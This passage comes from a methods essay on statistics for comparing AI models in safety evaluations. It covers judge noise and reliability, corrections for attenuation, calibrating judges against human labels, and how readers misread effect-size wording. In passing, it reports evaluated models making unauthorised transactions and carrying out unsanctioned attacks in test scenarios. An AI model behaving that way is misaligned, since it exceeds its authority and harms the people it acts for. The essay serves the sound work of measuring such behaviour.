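The two sides mostly agree on the practical question. In *Loken and Gelman are still wrong* (2023), Schimmack accepts that researchers who ignore selection for significance can't claim the true correlation is stronger than the one they observed. He also warns on his blog, Replication Index, against correcting a selected estimate for unreliability. In GRADED, that correction would divide the published d of 0.81 by √0.64 and give 1.01, twice the true value.

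Noise also gives researchers more chances to find a significant result. Schimmack simulated two measures of the same outcome, each with a reliability of 0.5. Each measure alone gave a significant result about 11% of the time, but at least one of the two did 19% of the time. An evaluator gets the same extra chance by trying a second judge whenever the first judge's scores show no significant difference. If both judges measured the same thing with perfect reliability, scoring the same responses again would not change the result.

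### Is the true gap probably larger?

Noise usually isn't a reason to think that the true difference between two models' average scores is larger than the reported one, because ordinary noise doesn't shrink a raw difference. Noise does shrink some other measures, but the reader still needs evidence that nothing else has inflated the result before concluding that the true effect is larger.

A small difference between the judge's error rates for two models can exaggerate the gap between them. In FLAGGED, where the error rates are equal, the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 8.5. If the judge wrongly flagged 7% of A's harmless responses instead of 5%, the recorded gap would be 10.1 points. The most useful evidence is therefore the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model separately, measured against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting these and say that studies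 rarely do. Measuring them requires a lot of labelling. Even if the judge's false-alarm rate is 5% for both models, it takes about 900 harmless responses from each to show that the two rates differ by less than 2 points.

Several common checks can't replace this evidence:

- **Agreement between versions of the judge's prompt.** *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found fairly good agreement between three versions, but cautions that they may share systematic errors.
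- **Simulated judge errors.** *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) randomly flipped labels in 1,000 simulations and found that the ranking of models barely changed. As its authors acknowledge, this doesn't rule out systematic bias.
- **A second judge from the same developer.** *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such models tend to make the same mistakes.

The reader should also check that both models took the evaluation under the same conditions, that the gap persists when the judge's instructions are worded differently, and that the evaluators chose their analysis before seeing the results. Using many scenarios also helps, but it reduces only the errors that come from selection and chance.

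Ecologists similarly debated whether measurement error had hidden part of the effect of nitrogen pollution on plant diversity. *Comment on Pescott & Jitlal 2020* argues that it had, partly because one study covered 239 grid squares, enough that error was much more likely to shrink the effect than exaggerate it. It makes this argument less confidently for another study, which had only 68 sites. Many safety evaluations have more scenarios than that, so for them the main doubt is whether the judge makes the same errors on both models.

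## Estimating the noise and correcting for it

Evaluators who know how noisy their scores are can estimate what an effect size would have been without the noise. The calculation is simple, but a bad estimate of the noise can make the corrected effect size less accurate than the original.

### Deciding what counts as noise

A recorded score can change because the judge grades the same response differently, someone rewords the instructions, or the model responds differently on another run. Evaluators have to decide which of these changes count as noise before they estimate the reliability, ρ, because each choice gives a different value.

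Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, decide whether variation between settings is noise by considering how people will report the result. If the report doesn't name a setting, and any other setting could stand in for it, the variation is noise to average over. Nobody reports a failure rate "on the judge's third attempt", so the judge's inconsistency is noise. But people do report "two-shot accuracy", so the effect of the number of solved examples in a prompt isn't noise. When in doubt, Li and Ni keep the settings separate, because averaging over them by mistake can hide a real difference, while separating them by mistake only makes differences harder to detect.

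Under this rule, a model's run-to-run variation would normally be noise, but in a safety evaluation it may be part of the risk. Suppose a model scores 0 on nine runs of a scenario and 100 on the tenth. Its true score of 10 looks mild, but one user in ten gets the worst possible response. If a judge mistakenly scores a harmless response 100, however, no user is worse off.

The corrected d depends on which noise the evaluator removes. If the judge again accounts for 81 of the 225 units of noise variance in GRADED and the evaluator removes only that share, the standard deviation is √(400 + 144) = 23.3 and d is 0.43, which compares the responses users would receive. Removing all 225 units gives a d of 0.50, which compares the models' average behaviour on each scenario. An evaluator who wants the chance that a response from A is worse than one from B should therefore remove only the judge's noise,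 which gives a probability of superiority (PS) of 0.62 instead of 0.64.

### Estimating reliability from repeats

The usual way to measure noise is to repeat the measurement. Here are invented scores for five of model A's scenarios in GRADED, with two graded runs each:

| Scenario | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average | Variance between the runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 35 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 | 45 | 25 | 35 | 200 |
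| 3 | 41 | 69 | 55 | 392 |
| 4 | 90 | 60 | 75 | 450 |
| 5 | 76 | 84 | 80 | 32 |

The last column averages 224.8, which is the estimated variance of the noise. The five averages have a variance of 512.5, but this still includes half the noise variance, because each average comes from two runs. Subtracting 112.4 leaves 400.1 for the true scores, so the reliability of a single run is

ρ = 400.1 / (400.1 + 224.8) = 0.64

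This is the simplest version of the intraclass correlation, and it treats the repeats as interchangeable. If each repeat uses a different wording and one wording raises every score, a two-way version can separate that shift from the rest of the noise.

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown both published in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of K runs:

ρ_K = K × ρ / (1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

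If a single run has a reliability of ρ = 0.64, the average of two runs has a reliability of 0.78, four runs 0.88 and ten runs 0.95. Li and Ni stress that a correction must use the reliability for the same number of runs as the score it corrects. A team that averages four runs in GRADED records a d of 0.47. Dividing that by √0.88 gives the correct value of 0.50, while dividing by the single-run √0.64 gives 0.59.

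For comparisons of two groups, the textbook chapter *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* specifies the pooled within-group reliability, here the reliability calculated within each model and then combined. Putting both models' scores into one calculation would count the difference between the models as true spread. If the gap in GRADED were 40 points, this mistake would raise ρ from 0.64 to 0.78 and make the correction too small.

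Five scenarios are far too few in practice. The 95% interval for the reliability in the table runs from −0.24 to 0.95. With 200 scenarios and the same estimate, it would run from 0.55 to 0.71.

### Low reliability with a consistent judge

Suppose that a much safer model takes the same five scenarios and scores 2 and 3, 3 and 2, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, and 2 and 3. The two runs never differ by more than one point on a 100-point scale. But the estimated reliability is −0.09, because the scenarios differ from one another even less than the runs do. (A true reliability can't be negative, but an estimate can if the noise happens to exceed the spread of the averages.)

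A stable reliability coefficient can be just as misleading. In one of Zhu's simulations, the judge's error rate rose from 10% to 20% while the responses became more varied, and the coefficient barely changed, from 0.451 to 0.457. Errors can also raise reliability if the judge repeats them within a response. The judge in Zhu's real data had a coefficient of 0.52, whereas independent errors at the same rate would have given an average of 0.47. Zhu recommends reporting the spread of the scores alongside any reliability coefficient. The standard deviation of the noise, in points, is also worth reporting because it depends much less on the choice of scenarios.

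### What recent studies have measured

The measured reliability of a language-model judge depends heavily on whether researchers rerun the same judge or compare different judges. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 score responses for misalignment three times at its most deterministic setting. The intraclass correlation was 0.977, and 94% of the scores were identical in all three runs. Agreement between two different judges was only 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Using 0.977 as the reliability would correct a d of 0.40 to 0.405, while using 0.627 would correct it to 0.51.

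*The Coin Flip Judge* also asked its two judges to pick the better of two responses, 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict on that task. Rewording the prompt changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested, and the two judges agreed on 76% of tasks. The response pairs were deliberately close in quality and both judges are small, older OpenAI models, so a current judge comparing a refusal with a bomb recipe should be much more consistent.

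Rewording the prompts had a milder effect in *What Makes a Good Response?* (Ivey, Field and Xiao, 2026), which used GPT-5.4 to rate answers from research interviews. Agreement with the median human rating averaged 0.74 with the original prompts, and 0.71 and 0.67 with two rewritten sets.

Li and Ni measured how reliably a single prompt format identifies the questions that are harder for a model under test. They gave 15 small open models four multiple-choice tests in 32 formats, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of solved examples. A single format's reliability was at most 0.65 for every model. On three of the four tests, averaging results across all 32 formats raised reliability to at least 0.91 wherever a single format's reliability was at least 0.2.

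Small amounts of noise can matter when models have similar scores. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for its average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, which was narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

Human ratings are noisy too. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), one person's rating had a reliability between 0.49 and 0.55, although the average of several people's ratings was acceptably reliable.

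### Reversing the attenuation

With a reliability, or the judge's error rates, the evaluator can run each attenuation formula backwards:

| Measure | Correction | Recorded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | d / √ρ | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Paired d_z | d_z / √(reliability of the differences) | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| PS | Φ(Φ⁻¹(PS) / √ρ) | 0.611 | 0.638 |
| Failure rate | (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) | 22% and 13.5% | 20% and 10% |
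| Win rate, if the judge flips a share ε of verdicts | (recorded rate − ε) / (1 − 2ε) | 0.70 | 0.75 |

For model A in FLAGGED, the failure-rate formula gives (0.22 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.17/0.85 = 20%. To correct a ratio, the evaluator can correct both failure rates and then divide. To correct Cliff's delta for graded scores, the evaluator converts it to PS, applies the correction and converts it back.

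The correction for PS assumes bell-shaped scores and noise, so it is unreliable for the lopsided scores that well-behaved models tend to produce. The correction for d requires only that the noise average zero and be unrelated to the true scores.

Correcting for noise makes the effect size larger but not more certain. *Artifacts and Bias in Effect Sizes* also divides both ends of the confidence interval by √ρ. With 200 scenarios per model, the recorded d of 0.40 has an interval from about 0.20 to 0.60, and the corrected d of 0.50 has one from about 0.25 to 0.75. The p-value doesn't change. The corrected interval is calculated as if ρ were known exactly, so in practice it should be somewhat wider.

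### A wrong reliability

Errors in ρ matter most when ρ is low, because the correction divides by its square root. Here is the recorded d of 0.40, whose true value is 0.50, with various estimates of ρ:

| Reliability used | 0.80 | 0.64 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected d | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.26 | 2.83 |

With a reliability of 0.30, the corrected d is 0.73, which is more than twice as far from the true value as the uncorrected 0.40. An evaluator could easily make this mistake by measuring the noise on a pilot set of very similar scenarios. If the true standard deviation in that set were 10 instead of 20, the estimated reliability would be 0.31.

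Li and Ni found much worse results with correlations. They used two scores for how hard an image is for a neural network to learn, each averaged over two training runs, on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. Within each class, they correlated the two scores across about 500 images and applied Spearman's correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. In 70 of the 100 classes, the corrected correlation fell outside the possible range of −1 to 1, and the most extreme had a magnitude of about 24,000. This happened because some of the estimated reliabilities were close to zero or negative.

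They also proved that the average squared error of this correction is infinite, even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. The squared result contains 1/ρ, and the chance that an estimate of ρ falls between zero and a small value shrinks only in proportion to that value. Estimates between 0.005 and 0.01 are half as likely as those between 0.01 and 0.02, but they make the squared result twice as large. Each halving therefore adds about as much to the average as the one before, so the total grows without limit. In practice, this matters when samples are small and reliability is low. With 200 scenarios and a true reliability of 0.64, an estimate near zero would almost never occur.

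They propose correcting the correlation only when the data show that both reliabilities are above zero. If either fails a significance test, the evaluator reports the uncorrected correlation and says that no correction was made. If both pass, the evaluator divides by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which keeps the correction conservative. In simulations with 50 units, three repeats and a reliability of 0.2, the rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time and did no better than never correcting. With 500 units, it cut the average squared error from 0.105 to 0.048.

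Only some of this carries over to d:

| Result for correlations | Does it apply to d? |
|---|---|
| A value above 1 exposes a bad correction | No. d has no maximum, so a corrected d of 1.26 looks plausible |
| The average squared error is infinite | Yes, by the same argument, because the square of d/√ρ also contains 1/ρ |
| The significance test and upper limit for reliability | Yes. They concern only the reliability, though they assume bell-shaped scores and noise |
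| With 50 units and three repeats, the rule multiplies the result by at most 2.12 | The limit is lower, at about 1.46, because d needs only one reliability |
| The rule more than halved the error with 500 units | Unknown. The simulations covered only correlations |

PS stays between 0 and 1, so its squared error can't be infinite, but a reliability near zero would push the corrected value to one end of that range.

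The rule gives unsurprising results when applied to GRADED. If two runs on 200 scenarios give a reliability of 0.64, the upper limit on that reliability is 0.69 and the corrected d is 0.48. The five scenarios in the earlier table also pass the test, but their upper limit is 0.90, so the corrected d is only 0.42. Leaving d almost unchanged is sensible here because five scenarios give so little information about the noise.

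### Prompt settings that reverse a ranking

No reliability correction helps if the setting determines which model scores higher. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice test with 2,365 questions, Li and Ni found that Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.8 percentage points higher than Qwen2-1.5B when the prompt contained no solved examples. With two solved examples, Llama scored 16.6 points lower than Qwen. Averaging the two settings gives Qwen a lead of 6.4 points and hides the reversal.

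The researchers found 16 such reversals among 270 pairs of models on four tests, and averaging the settings produced a single winner in 15 of them. Reversals may be less common than this count suggests, because Llama-3.2-3B was involved in 15 of the 16. On ARC-Easy, its accuracy recovered from 67% to 89% when the researchers presented the solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The cause was therefore largely one model's trouble with one format, which an evaluator who had tested only one setting would not have known.

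Li and Ni therefore compare models within each setting and name an overall winner only if the same model clearly does better in every setting. This method misses some real differences. In simulations where the ranking was the same in both settings, it identified 89.5% of winners, compared with nearly 100% for averaging.

The models must also be tested with the same set of wordings. Li and Ni compared a model with itself, using half of the wordings and option orders for one side and the rest for the other. Averaging the settings produced a false winner 18.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for their own method.

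### Calibrating the judge with human labels

The correction for failure rates requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures them with a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. It then applies the formula in the table above, which the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

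The confidence interval has to reflect the limited number of scenarios and the limited number of human labels. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is

[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − c)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + c² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ] / (sens + spec − 1)²

In this formula, r is the recorded rate, c is the corrected rate, n is the number of scenarios, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses in the calibration set. For model A in FLAGGED, with 200 scenarios and 100 labelled responses of each kind, the corrected rate is 20%, plus or minus about 8 points. Even with unlimited scenarios, the margin would still be about 4 points because of uncertainty about the judge.

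Most of that remaining uncertainty comes from the harmless responses, because they are the majority and the false-alarm rate applies to all of them. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for dividing up the labelling work, which in this case works out to labelling about five harmless responses for every two harmful ones.

Their simulations used a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. With 1,000 test items and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, while ordinary intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did. But the corrected intervals can be wide. When the researchers estimated six chatbots' win rates with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the intervals averaged between 18 and 27 percentage points wide. In one example, they say about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, though their formula seems to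 require about 200 of each kind.

Evaluators who have human labels could instead use them alone to estimate the failure rate directly. Lee and colleagues work out when this is more precise than using the judge, assuming that the judge can grade an unlimited number of responses. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the judge can help only if both are at least about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was good enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

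Direct human labelling has an even greater advantage when failures are rare. By the same formula, a judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 helps only if the failure rate is above about 6%, and one with 0.99 only if it is above about 1%. All of this assumes the human labels are correct.

### Why each model needs its own calibration

Calibrating the judge once and using the result for every model takes half as much labelling when there are two models, and most of the calibration error cancels in the comparison. In FLAGGED, with unlimited scenarios and 100 labels of each kind, a shared calibration would leave a margin of about 1 point around the 10-point difference, compared with about 6 points for separate calibrations of the same size.

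The narrow margin is correct only if the judge has the same error rates for both models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had two language models judge the answers and summarised each judge's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers:

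| | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge quality on Gemma 3's answers | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Judge quality on Qwen 2.5's answers | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Uncorrected difference (truth: +4.8 points) | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected, shared calibration | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The uncorrected comparison favoured the wrong model, and correcting it with a shared calibration made the error much larger. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have had good reason to trust the wrong result. Separate calibrations removed this false confidence, but the judges were so poor that the intervals were around 100 points wide.

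PPI++, in the last row, starts from the average of the human labels and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the test and its average on the labelled responses. That fraction approaches zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate approaches the average of the human labels instead of dividing by a number near zero. Here it got the direction of the gap right but overstated its size, and most of its intervals did not contain the true value.

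Fiedler's results on mathematics questions are more worrying, because nothing looked wrong in advance. The judges were moderately good, and their quality didn't differ significantly between the two models. The true gap was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, but the shared calibration put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals again excluded zero. When the models are close, it is therefore not enough to check that the two error rates don't differ significantly.

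PPI++ did better here, but Lee and colleagues show that the method behind it is biased if failures are more common in the calibration set than in the test. Safety evaluators will often want a calibration set with extra failures, because 200 random responses from a model that fails 1% of the time would contain about two failures. Sensitivity and specificity can still be correct in such a set if the added failures are as easy or hard to recognise as those in the test.

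### Reducing the noise instead

Repeating the measurement reduces the noise without a correction formula, and it makes any later correction less sensitive to a wrong reliability estimate. With ten runs per scenario, GRADED gives a recorded d of 0.49. If the evaluator wrongly believed that a single run had a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of 0.81 for the average of ten runs, and the corrected d would be 0.54. The same mistake with one run per scenario would give a corrected d of 0.73.

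Repeating a measurement removes only the noise that changes between repeats. *The Coin Flip Judge* found that a judge needed 11 votes on average for its majority to match its 50-vote majority with 95% probability, but the 50-vote majority can itself be wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared judges' repeated votes with the correct answers and found that the errors were strongly correlated across repeats, at 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes contain about as much information as one independent vote, and at 0.70 about as much as 1.3.

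Combining different judges reduced error less than it would have if their errors had been independent. When the cause of an error is known, changing the procedure can be more effective. The newest MiniMax judge changed 14.7% of its verdicts when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses. An evaluator can correct for this order effect by running every comparison in both orders and averaging the results, but not by repeating comparisons in one order.

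### Estimating everything in one model

Evaluators can fit a statistical model that includes the noise, instead of estimating reliability first and dividing by it afterwards. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's software for this. The software treats repeated runs as nested within test items, items within topics, and topics within broader domains, and estimates the variation at every level together.

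The main benefit is partial pooling, which pulls extreme results toward the average when they have little evidence behind them. Suppose model A scores 90 on a single run of one scenario in GRADED. A's average is 55 and the reliability is 0.64, so the best estimate of its true score on that scenario is 55 + 0.64 × (90 − 55) ≈ 77. More runs would reduce the pull. The evaluator can also calculate d directly from the estimated spread of the true scores. If the data can't determine that spread, this should give a wide interval, whereas dividing by an estimated reliability can give a single absurd number.

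Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 results each, but warn that checking the fit takes considerable work. The evaluator must also state prior assumptions about plausible values, which matter most when data are scarce. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web page, when AISI compared two models, the method gave similar differences to ordinary t-tests but more detail about their size and uncertainty.

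Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, instead models how each test item separates weak from strong candidates. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. The probability that a model responds safely to an item is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability (here, its tendency to respond safely), b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, or how sharply the item separates models near that difficulty. A difference in θ is an effect size. If two models differ by 1 and an item's discrimination is 1.5, the safer model's odds of responding safely to it are e^1.5, or 4.5, times as high. The scale comes from an assumption that abilities across models follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the difference depends on which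 models the researchers included.

An item that nearly every model passes does little to distinguish safer models from less safe ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose informative items for each model during the test and could recover several full benchmark scores from about ten items. They also found that the eight benchmarks don't measure safety as a single quality. Models that refused more harmful requests tended to do worse on a benchmark of harmless requests that merely look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

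Estimates of discrimination are noisy, because 192 models are few by the standards of educational testing. The researchers split the models into two halves to see how well the estimates held up. On AdvBench, the 25 items that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the figure was 38%. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

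Neither approach by itself removes a judge's systematic errors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per item at the most deterministic setting and accepted the verdicts of each benchmark's own judge, which for AdvBench is a search for matching text. Any bias against a model in those verdicts therefore also biases that model's θ.

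## What readers take from each figure

In OpenAI's simulation of past coding tasks, the gap in serious flags between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was 0.07 percentage points, or 53% in relative terms. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first may get a very different idea of how much safer Astra is than a reader who sees only the second.

### What reports print

In its system card for Astra, OpenAI often prints failure rates side by side. Its table for the simulated office tasks covers four models and seven kinds of misbehaviour. Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions, for example, was 38.0% and Astra's was 6.8%. Readers can calculate any measure of the difference from such a pair, but not its uncertainty, because the table gives neither confidence intervals nor numbers of runs. OpenAI does give 95% intervals for a test with a fixed set of jailbreak prompts.

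The card also shows how much a single published figure can leave out. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, OpenAI reports scores with and without a penalty for long responses. Sol scores slightly higher than the older GPT-5.5 with the penalty (57.0 against 56.5) but lower without it (55.6 against 58.4).

Shorter documents contain less of this detail. The system card follows "53% fewer" serious flags with the counts for both models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a brief public summary, gives only "roughly half as many flags", so its readers can't tell whether Sol received 70 serious flags or 7,000. The summary also uses "significantly" five times to compare Astra with earlier models, without mentioning a statistical test. In the system card, OpenAI uses the term in its technical sense at least once, for a decline on image tests that was "not statistically significant", but readers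 have to guess which sense applies elsewhere.

Other summaries compare models in words. Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all of its cybersecurity evaluations, and its summary for Opus 5 describes that model as "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5. AISI sums up its supply-chain test in one line, writing that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks "more frequently than previous OpenAI models". That wording would be just as accurate if the gap between Astra and Sol were one percentage point instead of 23.

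Writers also differ in how large a gap must be before they call it a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an outside company's test of hacking ability, gives Astra 52% and Sol 51% on evasion and calls the result "essentially unchanged". Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* puts GPT-5.5 "ahead of" Claude Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks, by 71.4% to 68.6%. AISI's suite has 95 tasks across four levels of difficulty. Even if all 95 were expert-level and each model attempted each task once, the 95% interval for that 2.8-point gap would run from about −10 to 16 points, though pairing the models' results by task could narrow it.

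AISI has also expressed a gap in months. It found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Months are easy to understand, but the gap in ability they represent depends on how fast models are improving. If progress speeds up, a constant six-month lag means a growing gap in ability. Months would be even harder to use for comparing safety, because newer models aren't always safer, as the supply-chain test showed.

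Some developers also publish checks of their judges. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether its models rate a transcript more favorably when told that Claude wrote it. For Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, the effect was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This is a raw difference, so readers can compare it with the gap between two models on the same scale. A bias of 0.2 points is small next to a gap of 2 points but large next to a gap of 0.3. The test covers only one kind of judge error. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluators in the Opus 4.8 card came largely from Claude's model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

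### Which sentences people prefer

In three online studies, Hanel and Mehler (*Beyond Reporting Statistical Significance*) showed 652 people seven descriptions of the same invented difference between two groups in a personality characteristic. Participants rated how informative each description was on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was a d of 0.43, about the size of the recorded difference in GRADED.

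One version used Cohen's U3, the share of one group that scores above the other group's average. U3 is 50% when two bell-shaped groups don't differ. Another version used a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data support a difference over no difference, but not how large the difference is.

| What the sentence gave | UK, 297 people | US, 149 people | UK, 206 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the difference was statistically significant | 4.71 | 3.50 | 5.06 |
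| U3: 67% of one group score above the other's average | 4.50 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Probability of superiority (PS): 62% | 4.39 | 4.82 | 5.13 |
| Overlap between the groups: 83% | 4.18 | 4.40 | 3.77 |
| Share of variance explained by group: 4% | 3.76 | 4.25 | 3.57 |
| Bayes factor: 20 | 3.26 | 3.72 | 3.17 |
| Cohen's d: 0.43 | 3.03 | 3.51 | 3.13 |

Across the three studies, 440 people rated U3 more informative than d, 95 rated d higher and 99 rated them equally. The preference for U3 over PS was weaker, at 243 to 159. Education made no significant difference. In the first study, people who knew more statistics gave d and the Bayes factor higher ratings, but they ranked the seven sentences in the same order as everyone else.

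These ratings probably measure how comfortable a sentence is to read more than how much readers learn from it. In the second and third studies, every sentence began by stating that the difference was significant, and six of the seven then added a figure. In the third study, the statement alone averaged 5.06, and adding d lowered the average to 3.13, even though the sentence then contained more information.

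Wording may explain much of d's poor result. The sentence for d included the statistic's name and a definition that used "means" and "standard deviation", while the sentences for U3 and PS had no technical name or formula. Hanel and Mehler acknowledge that jargon may be the reason. A sentence such as "the gap is less than half the typical distance of a score from its average" might have done better, but they didn't test one like it.

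### Preference, understanding and decisions

A format that people like may still mislead them. In the first study, people rated the statement that the difference was statistically significant highest on average, even though it doesn't include the size of the difference.

In one task in the second study, participants read that a study of about 40,000 people had found women to be more anxious than men, and estimated the share of women who are more anxious than the average man. They answered a similar question about caring for others. The published research implied that the correct answer to both questions was 61%.

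| | Anxiety | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct share | 61% | 61% |
| Average guess | 68% | 72% |
| Middle half of the guesses | 60–78.5% | 60–81.5% |
| Average guess, converted to d | 0.47 | 0.59 |

The correct d was just under 0.3, so the average reader overestimated it considerably. The spread of the guesses is more striking, because all the readers had seen the same sentence. Converted to d, the middle half of the guesses about anxiety ran from 0.25 to 0.79, which is just above Cohen's threshold for "small" to just below his threshold for "large".

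The overestimates may come partly from the answer scale, which ran from 50% to 100%. A guess could be at most 11 points too low but up to 39 points too high, and someone who clicked at random would have averaged 75%. Participants may also have relied on their own ideas about men and women. Even if both explanations are right, readers who see only "higher" have to guess the size of the difference, as do readers of a safety report that describes one model as "significantly safer".

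The task didn't compare formats, so we can't tell from it whether people understand U3 better than d. In the third study, the only comprehension question was which group had the higher average. Of 231 people, 25 answered incorrectly, and Hanel and Mehler excluded them as inattentive. That is reasonable in a study of preferences, but a study of understanding would need to keep attentive readers who answered incorrectly.

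Confidence intervals are also difficult, even for professionals. Hanel and Mehler cite a 2014 study by Hoekstra and colleagues in which only 3% of researchers rejected all six false statements about such intervals. One possible mistake is to read the error bar around an average as the range of the scores. In GRADED with 200 scenarios per model, the 95% intervals are about 51.5 to 58.5 for model A's average and 41.5 to 48.5 for model B's. Because the bars don't touch, a reader might conclude that A nearly always behaves worse, even though about two-thirds of A's scores lie between 30 and 80 and two-thirds of B's between 20 and 70. With 20,000 scenarios, the bars would be a tenth as long, but the scores would overlap just as much.

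A reader can also understand a figure and still make a bad decision with it. In the earlier example of models E and F, a reader who understands that E tends to score higher might choose F, even though only F ever gives the worst possible response. To test decisions, researchers would have to ask people which model to release and score their choices by the harm that followed. Hanel and Mehler's participants made no such choices, so the studies can't show whether people who prefer U3 would use it well.

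### From psychology to safety evaluations

U3 is a popular measure, but it is misleading for yes/no flags. In FLAGGED, the judge flags 22% of A's responses and 13.5% of B's. If a flag counts as 1 and a pass as 0, B's average is 0.135, so every flagged response from A is above it and every other response is below it. U3 is therefore 22%, which is A's failure rate. A reader who knows that 50% means no difference would wrongly conclude that A is much safer than B. Graded scores cause the same problem if most of them are zero.

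Direction also matters more in safety evaluations. Hanel and Mehler told participants in the first study that it was irrelevant whether men or women scored higher, but a safety reader needs to know which model is worse, and "A beats B 61% of the time" could easily mislead them about that.

Statisticians often recommend raw units for general readers. In recommendations published by the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences (NISS), a task force on education statistics observed that most people can interpret a difference of $250 but not an effect size of 0.85. The dollar difference is clear because people already know what a dollar is worth, so the argument supports reporting counts of failures much more strongly than reporting average scores on a judge's scale.

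Some medical outcomes resemble flags, such as whether a patient had a stroke. Hanel and Mehler cite work by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) for the view that people find absolute frequencies easy to understand. But a reader of a safety evaluation can understand "22 of 100" and still wrongly apply it to ordinary conversations. In a drug trial, 22 side effects among 100 patients are a reasonable forecast for the next 100 similar patients, whereas 22 failures in 100 test scenarios don't predict how many failures will occur in the next 100 ordinary conversations.

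Readers of safety reports are also more specialised than the participants in these studies. Only 13 of the 297 participants in the first study reported a lot of statistical training. Engineers and regulators may find d less off-putting, though the result for confidence intervals suggests that experts can misunderstand even familiar figures.

### GRADED in plain sentences

The table describes the recorded result of GRADED with 200 scenarios per model. The last column lists mistakes readers could make based on the wording, but researchers have not counted these mistakes. The sentence about paired scenarios assumes a correlation of 0.7 between the models' true scores.

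| Format | Sentence | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | A scored significantly higher for misbehaviour than B (p < 0.001). | The gap is large. |
| Raw difference | A averaged 55 out of 100 for misbehaviour and B averaged 45. | A misbehaves in 10 more scenarios per hundred. |
| d | A's average was 0.40 standard deviations higher. | A misbehaves 40% more. |
| U3 | 66% of A's scores were above B's average. | A misbehaves in 66% of scenarios. |
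| PS | A random score from A is higher than a random score from B 61% of the time. | A does worse on 61% of scenarios. |
| Paired PS | A scored higher than B on 65% of scenarios. | A behaves much worse on those scenarios. |
| Overlap | The two models' scores overlap by 84%. | The models behave identically in 84% of scenarios. |
| Variance explained | The choice of model explains 4% of the variation in scores. | The choice of model hardly matters. |
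| Rank | B came first and A came second. | B is safe. |

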